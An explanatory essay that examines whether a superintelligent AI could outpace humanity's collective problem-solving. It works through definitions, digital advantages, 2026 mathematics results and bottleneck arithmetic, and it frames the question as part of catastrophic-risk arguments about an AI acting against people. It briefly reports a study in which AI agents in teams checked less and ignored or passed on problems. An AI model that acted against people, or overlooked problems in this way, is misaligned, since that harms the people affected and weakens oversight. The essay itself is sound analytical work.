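# What limits how far an AI could outpace humanity's collective problem-solving

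## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms large groups of human experts, not only the best individual, on virtually all tasks. Some arguments about catastrophic risk assume that people will build one, and that it would have access to the world's data and run as many copies that communicate quickly with each other. On this view, it could solve problems faster than all of humanity together, and people could neither keep up with its plans nor repair the damage in time.

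Humanity's collective problem-solving is what a large, well-coordinated group of people can achieve with its tools, institutions and stored knowledge, and it goes far beyond what one person can do. For example, companies build hundreds of airliners a year, though no individual could build one. So being cleverer than any person would not be nearly enough for an AI to outpace humanity. How much more it would need depends on how the claim is worded, and people who make the claim often word it loosely.

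### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the idea in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition compares the machine with a single person, so a machine could meet it and still be less capable than an industry or a scientific field.

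Good had come closer to the collective question three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) pointed out that machines could communicate tightly enough to act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech. Good expected "giant strides every month" on problems such as those of medicine, and guessed 1978 as the date. Directly after the essay, an editor of the volume objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a long time to make appreciable progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, has not aged well, but anyone who argues that an AI would outpace humanity still has to answer the objection.

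In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge took up Good's argument and expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence, which Good had not done. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity" is something beyond that. Vinge found the strong kind hard to describe, and illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

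The philosopher Nick Bostrom at first still compared AI with individual people. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under that definition, an AI could be superintelligent and still solve fewer problems than the scientists it was competing with.

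Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki have briefly defined. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals.

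*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses an example to distinguish speed from numbers. A person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra minds help when a task splits into parts, but they also require more communication. Bostrom thought that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so that all three have the same "indirect reach". That may be right, but "eventually" leaves open how long this would take, which matters for whether an AI could outpace humanity.

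### The bar that Google DeepMind researchers set

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), offers a much more usable standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as one person, at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A collective's performance is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it could recruit from all of humanity, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, don't qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

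They then put rough numbers on it. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With 30,000 experts, the humans put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the AI has about one calendar year to beat them.

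Genewein and colleagues also consider a harder test, which they call "human obsolescence". An AI passes if it performs virtually identically on its own and together with a large group of people. People who have an AI can always ignore it, so the people and the AI together perform at least as well as the people alone. An AI that performs equally well without the people is therefore at least as good as they are, though not necessarily ten times better. An AI that is ten times better can still fail the test. If the people score 100, the AI scores 1,000 and the two together score 1,300, the AI fails because the people add 30% to what it can do alone.

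The difference could be large if people keep using AI to amplify their own abilities long after it has overtaken them. Genewein and colleagues keep the expert-group definition, partly because the word "obsolescence" makes it easy to forget that people would still have to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile. Arguments about risk also need to keep the quantities separate, because an AI that acts against people loses their help. The relevant figure is then P(A), or something between P(A) and P(A+H) if some people cooperate.

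### What "outpace" can mean

An AI might solve the same problems as humanity but sooner, solve problems that humanity would never solve, or be ahead in every field at once. People often move between these claims without noticing, and the evidence for each is different.

An AI's advantage over experts can come from speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, describes four experiments in which AI systems and expert humans tried by text to change people's views on policy and how much they might give to charity. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. But when the researchers held an AI to human response speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. The AI's advantage came from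 giving people more information quickly. That advantage is real, and the people being persuaded have no reason to care where it comes from, but it is not evidence that the AI could find an argument the experts would never have found.

Vinge's dog comparison suggests that no amount of speed would improve the quality of a mind's thinking. Genewein and colleagues lean the other way. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, amounted to superintelligence. The dog comparison is probably misleading here, because a dog leaves no notes, whereas a human-level mind can write, build instruments and start the next century's work from the results of the last. Still, this only shows that the claim about "never" needs a deadline. If a problem would take humanity 500 years and an AI 50, the difference is one of speed, but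 only the AI would solve the problem this century.

The best evidence that AI can do what specialists have not managed comes from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' list of 2026 results includes an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about quantum speed-ups, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Specialists had tried and failed to prove it, though we cannot know whether they would eventually have succeeded. The result carries over poorly to other fields because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a computer can check it immediately. An AI could be far better at mathematics than any living mathematician and still take as long as a hospital to find out whether a drug works.

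An AI can also have breadth without outperforming a collective. Forecasting is a reasonable test of this because its questions cover many subjects. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI models were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance. *The copier line*, an analysis of the questions that came from prediction markets, compared each entry with the market price it had received along with the question. A market price pools the judgement of many traders, so it is a modest example of collective problem-solving. Of 527 entries with enough data to test, 442 scored worse than that price. None beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of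 tests, and neither did the superforecasters' median.

The words "at once" matter because the Google DeepMind bar concerns one problem at a time. An AI could be faster than any research field and still solve fewer problems than all of humanity. Suppose humanity has 300 groups of 30,000 experts, each working on its own ten-year problem. Together they solve an average of 30 problems a year. Now suppose an AI needs all its chips for a full year to solve one such problem. It is ten times as fast as any one group, but its total output is one-thirtieth of humanity's. To outpace humanity as a whole, it would need more than 30 times the chips, or algorithms more than 30 times as efficient.

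### Which tools the humans have

Traders on prediction markets can use AI too, so some of the "human" judgement in a market price may come from machines. Nearly every comparison between AI and humans has this problem. Vinge noted in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he counted such teams as a route to superhuman intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already "superintelligent" compared with our ancestors before technology, because of accumulated tools and knowledge rather than better brains. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of people using AI at forecasting or persuasion. The persuasion experiments do not settle that prediction, because they compared AI systems with experts who had no AI to help them.

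Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target. At the absurd extreme, people allowed to use any tool they can invent could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. The thought experiment therefore limits its experts to the technology of 2010. They get computers, the internet and a decade, which Genewein and colleagues judge too little to build a superintelligence.

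A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it can go out of date, as it did in the forecasting result. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the claim of parity compared steadily improving AI systems with a human baseline from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the design seems fair. A 2024 baseline can show that AI has improved since then, but not how AI compares with what the same people could do in 2026 with 2026 tools. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

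A comparison has to state which tools the humans have, because this can greatly change the size of the AI's lead. Suppose an AI solves a problem ten times as fast as a group with 2010 technology, and a group with current AI tools solves it four times as fast as the 2010 group. The AI is then 2.5 times as fast as the group with current tools. If that group had an AI as good as the one it was competing against, most of the remaining lead might disappear. The 2010 baseline is sensible for measuring technical progress but wrong for an argument about catastrophe, because the people trying to prevent the catastrophe would have the tools available at the time.

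### Terms and order of checks

Even a precise claim can fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as a bottleneck, which is a step or input that limits the pace of the whole process. Speeding up anything else helps little. If a medicine needs a four-year trial, the result will take at least four years, however quickly the chemistry is done. Some ten-year projects contain waits longer than a year, so the "factor of 10" in the Google DeepMind bar is best read as a rough figure.

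Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They stress that each figure is uncertain. They also leave open whether abilities would rise exponentially with this growth or only at a steady pace, so ten times the effective compute may not mean ten times the problem-solving.

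Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. It could make an estimate for today's system out of date before a long project ends. Someone who accepts every bottleneck for a given AI can still argue that the AI will improve itself past them. But improving an AI is also a project that requires running experiments and obtaining chips, so this argument has to be tested in the same way as the original claim.

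A workable order for those checks is the following.

1. Write the claim out in full: which problem, by what date, against which people with which tools, and whether the AI is supposed to be ahead in one field or in all of them.
2. Work out what the AI gains over a human collective from global data, copying and fast communication.
3. Divide the problem into steps and find the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.
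4. Check whether there is enough compute to run the copies and test their ideas.
5. Check whether the available data contain the relevant knowledge or skill at all.
6. Ask how far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments. This comes before the experiments themselves because it decides how many are left to run.
7. Estimate how long the remaining experiments take.
8. Do the same for physical execution, which means building, moving, powering and obtaining permission.
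9. Compare whatever lead survives with the lead that a catastrophe would require. The two can differ widely in either direction: an AI might be far ahead in mathematics without being able to do much harm, or only slightly ahead at something like breaking into computers and do a great deal.

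## Working out what an AI gains from global data, copying and fast communication

People who expect an AI to outpace humanity usually point to more than its intelligence. An AI runs on computers, so its owners can speed it up, copy it and connect the copies. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital over biological intelligence and argue that all of them grow with computing power. The advantages are real, and some are enormous, but they help much more with some kinds of work than others.

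### What computers add

Today's large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take in several books within seconds, far faster than a person can. More computing power can also speed up an AI's thinking, either by running one chain of reasoning faster or by running many in parallel. A brain can't be sped up in either way, though Genewein and colleagues expect both to bring diminishing returns at some point.

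AI memory also differs from human memory. Models have already memorised large parts of the internet, and their working memory (the text they can take into account at one time) can hold whole books. An AI can move to another computer, in principle even while it is running, and its owners can pause it for as long as they like.

Copying may matter most, because a copy of an AI includes everything the original has learned, so developers have to train a specialist only once. If a human expert takes 25 years of upbringing and education, then 30,000 experts take 750,000 person-years before they start work. An AI company could train one specialist, start 30,000 copies on Monday and halt them on Friday. The company would still need enough chips to run them, which can be a severe limit.

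Digital intelligence also has drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues mention an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people benefit from communicating slowly, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to do this, and may never learn to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. The mathematical results of 2026 make Lawrence's worry look weaker, at least for mathematics.

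### How copies pool what they learn

People mostly share what they know through language, which is slow. In *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits of information a second on average. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Speakers of some languages produce more syllables a second, but each syllable carries less information, so the rates are similar.

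A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, a very long list of numbers. This gives copies of an AI another way to learn together.

1. All copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy works through different material and calculates, for every weight, which small change would have reduced its errors. This list of changes is its update.
3. The computers average the updates from all the copies.
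4. Every copy applies the same averaged update, so all the copies are identical again.

If *w* is the list of weights and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the updates from *n* copies, the new weights are *w* + (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. For example, if the updates from three copies would change one weight by +2, +4 and −3, all three copies change it by +1. Each copy therefore learns from material that only the others have seen. Developers already train large models this way on thousands of chips.

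An update for a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 13,000 years to say it all, while a single 400-gigabit-per-second network link could carry it in 40 seconds.

The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because much of an update is redundant, whereas Coupé and colleagues' figure already accounts for the predictability of speech. But even if engineers could compress the update a thousandfold, reading it aloud would still take 13 years.

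Averaging works only for copies of the same network, and it keeps them the same. The more completely copies share what they learn, the less they differ, and differences are useful in a group. Very different AIs can share records of experience, but Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose one AI gives a drug only to patients who look strong, and its records don't mention how the patients looked. Another AI that learns from those records will overestimate how well the drug works.

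### Reading a year of science

The easiest way to judge the claim that an AI would have "the world's data" is with a calculation. Suppose scientists publish three million papers a year, averaging 7,500 words each. Language models process text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of a word, so the average paper has about 10,000 tokens and the year's papers have about 30 billion.

The software developer Simon Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra, a public OpenAI model, would cost $15 million, or $50 per million tokens. Reading usually costs less than writing, so we assume $10 per million tokens read. We also assume that one copy reads 10,000 tokens a second, and that a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year and earns $100,000.

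| | One person | One AI copy | 1,000 AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the year's papers | 750 years | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| Cost | $75 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |

So the AI's advantage in reading would remain overwhelming even if any one of these assumptions changed fivefold. But an AI that has read every paper has not necessarily connected their findings. If a copy can hold a million tokens in its working memory, it can compare about 100 papers at a time. Three million papers form 4.5 trillion pairs, and reading every pair together would take 90 quadrillion tokens and cost $900 billion. An AI therefore has to choose which papers to compare, as a human scholar does, though it can try vastly more combinations. Training a model on the papers helps because it can then recall some of their contents, though imperfectly, without rereading them.

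Published research probably contains useful connections that nobody has noticed. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten painfully in the cold, with papers on fish oil. The first set reported that patients tended to have thick blood, clumping platelets and overreactive blood vessels. The second reported that fish oil reduced all three. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious inference that fish oil might help with Raynaud's. Swanson called such unnoticed connections between published findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

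Swanson's inference was only a hypothesis. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. An AI could have made Swanson's inference and thousands like it in seconds, but many would have been wrong, and it would still have needed trials in patients to find out which were right.

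### What makes groups of people capable

People communicate slowly, but a group can still do more than its members could alone. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. Talented, diverse people can do better together on a task than any one of them could alone. Groups can also do things that no single person can, such as operating a nuclear submarine.

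Specialisation is the easier of the two for an AI to match. Developers can give copies different instructions, tools and training, and a copy doesn't need a decade to qualify.

Diversity is harder to gain, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose *N* people estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their estimates then helps as much as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent estimates, while a million copies with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to just under two. These correlations are only illustrations, but no number of copies can be equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent estimates.

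The formula applies to pooling judgements. If a computer can recognise a correct answer, the group needs only one success, so extra attempts keep helping for much longer. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find one. But they will all fail if every copy has the same blind spot. Using different models or training copies differently reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since most models learn from much the same text.

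Human groups also accumulate knowledge over generations. *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that inventions depend less on lone geniuses than on how ideas spread and combine in a society. In this account, the rate of innovation depends on how many people are connected, how faithfully they pass on what they know and how much they differ. By that standard, AI copies are very well connected and can pass on knowledge perfectly, but they differ too little. I expect a society of copies to be very good at improving and combining existing ideas but less reliable at producing the unusual idea that turns out to matter.

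The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and nobody has all of it. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by using the empty space on half-filled cargo ships. Much of this knowledge never reaches a database, and it goes out of date quickly. Prices summarise some of it, so people can react to a shortage without knowing its cause. An AI can read prices too, and it would learn a lot about ships if every shipping office used it. But it would then depend on those offices for current information, which is a weaker position than already having the world's data.

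### How AI agents have worked together so far

An AI agent is a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or posting messages. The largest test of whether a crowd of agents becomes more capable than its members gave a very negative result. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social media platform with over two million AI agents. The researchers planted their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post three kinds of task.

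The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Two leading models working alone answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. On MoltBook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of questions, mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments. Among the 35 questions that did get comments, at least one comment contained the right answer for 11.4%, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 8.6%. The single models scored 14.3% and 20.0% on those 35 questions. Small differences mean little with so few questions. In another run on the same 35, the model that had scored 14.3% scored 8.6%.

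The second task was school arithmetic, with the necessary facts scattered across comments by different agents. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no response from ordinary members. But when agents tried to solve a problem, they were right 11 times out of 12. In the third task, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 threads, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, only 6 of which continued the count correctly.

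Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, which seems right. But nobody had asked the agents on MoltBook to solve anything, and two million people on a social network might not do well at answering strangers' exam questions either. The DeepMind bar concerns well-coordinated groups, so the fair comparison is with agents that someone has organised around a task.

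Organised teams of agents can also act less safely than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that much of the difference on software and consulting tasks came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both the problem and the remedies are familiar from large offices. The study was about safety rather than speed, but a team that overlooks its own mistakes is also likely to solve fewer problems.

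In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which users shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This partly supports the argument that an AI could outpace humanity. Companies and countries lose a great deal to conflicting interests, and an AI whose copies all pursued the same goal would avoid much of that loss. It would still need to divide up the work and check it.

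### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is the clearest test of these advantages because it needs almost no physical work. Three results from the fall of 2026 show what AI could do in mathematics with different amounts of human help.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on roughly 9%. For most of these problems, people only chose the problem and wrote a single prompt. No human research group could attempt 4,000 open problems at once, so the breadth of the model's work is impressive.

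OpenAI's September result shows what many agents can do on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of them. OpenAI's model proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which was one of the accepted ways to resolve the problem.

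Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the effort at roughly 10,000 agents and the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI, quoted by Willison, reported that the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced around 130 billion tokens. At the price Willison uses, those tokens would cost $6.5 million. A person talking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to produce the same amount of text.

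But the total was spread across 10,000 agents, and each one looks much less alien. On average, an agent produced about 41 tokens, or 31 words, a second, about 12 times as fast as a person talks, and sent about three messages an hour. So the agents did not need anything like the 13,000-year advantage of exchanging weight updates. They coordinated by sending messages, as people do, and much of their advantage came from their numbers and from working day and night.

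How much the agents owed to people is disputed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using AI on the same problem, building on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof, though its method was similar. Whoever is right, the final push took 88 hours, and comparing that with all the years people had spent on the problem would be misleading.

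The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

The next day, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks,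 which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

The human contribution to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was large. By Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and looked for a similar situation in the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from then on, with dozens of steps that astonished him. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends 41 days later. The proof is therefore also an example of a collective brain, since a mathematician and an AI at one company built on the published work of a rival company's AI.

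Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* says more cautiously that the result "seems to have required" his expertise. An earlier attempt gives some support to both views. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to try to solve the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Anthropic reported that Claude did not solve it but found a smaller new result. This isn't a controlled comparison, because we don't know how much the models improved between the two attempts.

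By the "human obsolescence" test, the Riemann proof suggests that in November 2026 an expert and an AI together could still do more than the AI alone, at least on the hardest problems. The October manuscripts suggest that this was no longer true of many easier problems, though these were still hard enough that people had left them open. I would not rely on the difference lasting.

Breadth of knowledge probably mattered a lot to the Riemann proof. In the annotated source list *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well enough to use it. The proof resembles Swanson's fish oil work on a much larger scale, with the important difference that a computer could confirm the answer within a day.

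The same list includes an example of fast reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

These successes may be selected, since OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium problems in September and announced a solution to one. But the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerous AI before it was solved, so it was not picked afterwards for having been easy. It was also solved much sooner than most people had expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most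 famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

AI systems have probably now passed the DeepMind bar on some mathematical problems, in the sense that tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology would not reliably have solved them in ten years. This is still far from passing the bar on virtually all tasks.

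### Proof and the rest of mathematics

The philosopher Toby Ord has responded to the excitement by arguing that proof is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and explain why a result is true. The people who chose OpenAI's 4,000 problems drew on the judgement of those who had posed them.

The Riemann proof shows how large the gap between proving a theorem and understanding its proof can be. Alpöge released no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. By November 22, Rubinstein had used several AI models to produce a 265-page guide to the argument, but the guide still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Lean can also confirm that a theorem is true without confirming that the accompanying explanation is right. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres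 lists a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond.

Ord's point is important to whether AI advances human understanding, and for the Riemann hypothesis that question may take years to answer. The point matters less to whether an AI could outpace people, because an AI can use a theorem that no person understands and can build directly on the 17 million lines. Posing good questions matters in both cases, because an AI that can't do so depends on people to choose what it works on. I know of no evidence that AI is incapable of choosing good questions, but the 2026 results are only weak evidence that it can.

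It is also unclear how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at any task whose results can be tested, including improving AI itself. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's claim is about testable work, and a wedding plan can't be checked the way a proof can.

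### Whether discoveries have accelerated

In October 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith published an essay called *A golden age of science is coming*. If that age has begun, it should eventually show up as a change in the overall rate of discoveries, and not only in impressive examples. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They collected public records of discoveries in three areas and checked whether the trend had changed around January 2026.

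Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. Researchers reported 9 in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August. Many of the new findings in both came from AI. But in one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the total rose by 45%. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come long after a flaw is found.

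METR found that mathematics research had probably accelerated, but that this was hard to measure. The main preprint server received roughly twice as many papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, in July 2026 as in January, but a count of papers is a poor measure of discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on the same server up to June and found no sign that each contained more results. He also found that titles and abstracts in AI research had become more alike since late 2022. This fits the concern about lost diversity, though it could also mean that more researchers were writing about language models.

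The mathematical part of both analyses is now out of date. When METR published its note, people had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 26 years. AI then helped to solve two more in under three months.

The third area was optimisation, or finding faster or more efficient ways to compute something. METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year from software improvements since 2013, and that pace had not changed. The note predates the fall's AI results on computational hardness, but its records mostly concern practical performance.

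METR offers several possible explanations for the differences between areas. People may have spent much more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, AI may be better suited to some problems than to others, and companies may keep their best optimisations secret. Secrecy seems quite plausible for AI research, where a more efficient method is worth a lot of money to a company's competitors.

The ease of checking a result can't fully explain the pattern. A computer can test a proof or a security flaw, but optimisations are easy to check as well. A third party tests every new version of Stockfish in 20,000 games against the same opponent. If easy checking, fast reading and unlimited copies were enough, Stockfish should have been among the first projects where AI produced similar results.

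## Dividing a problem into steps and finding the slowest

An AI that reads and thinks far faster than people may still have to wait for the same things they do, such as a drug trial or the games that test a new version of Stockfish. Estimating how much sooner an AI would solve a problem therefore requires separating the work it speeds up from the work it doesn't.

### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for this comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a computer would help much less than buyers might hope. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run one after another. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds, so he estimated that the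 maximum speed-up was five to seven times.

Amdahl's law, as Saylor Academy and most textbooks now write it, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*S* is the speed-up of the whole job, meaning the old time divided by the new time. *p* is the share of the old time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

Suppose a project takes ten years, four of which are thinking, and an AI does the thinking 100 times faster. The thinking now takes 0.04 years and everything else still takes six, so the project takes 6.04 years. That is about 1.7 times faster overall, and reducing the thinking time to zero would save only another two weeks.

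| Share of the time that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An AI whose only advantage is thinking 100 times faster can reach the DeepMind bar's factor of 10 only if thinking takes up at least 91% of the experts' time. The table also shows that small errors matter a lot when the AI can speed up nearly all of a job. Someone who estimates that it could speed up 90%, when the truth is 99%, gets a ceiling that is too low by a factor of ten. It's therefore better to estimate the slow part directly than to estimate the fast part and subtract.

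### The critical path

The shares in Amdahl's law are shares of calendar time, not of effort or money. This distinction matters when people do several things at once, because the length of the project then depends on its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

Suppose a team wants to build a telescope. The design takes four years, making the mirror takes three more and installation takes one, so this chain of steps takes eight years. Meanwhile, the team applies for permission to build on a mountain. Permission takes five years to get and is needed before installation, so the second chain takes six years. The whole project takes eight years, the length of the longer chain.

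Suppose an AI now does the design 100 times faster. The first chain shrinks to about four years, but the permit and installation still take six, so the project speeds up by a factor of 1.3. Amdahl's law applied to the first chain alone would give 2.0. Once the design takes less than two years, speeding it up further doesn't shorten the project. Anyone calculating the speed-up therefore has to find the critical path again after every improvement.

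Copies of an AI can do independent steps at the same time, but they can't start a step until they have the results it depends on. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

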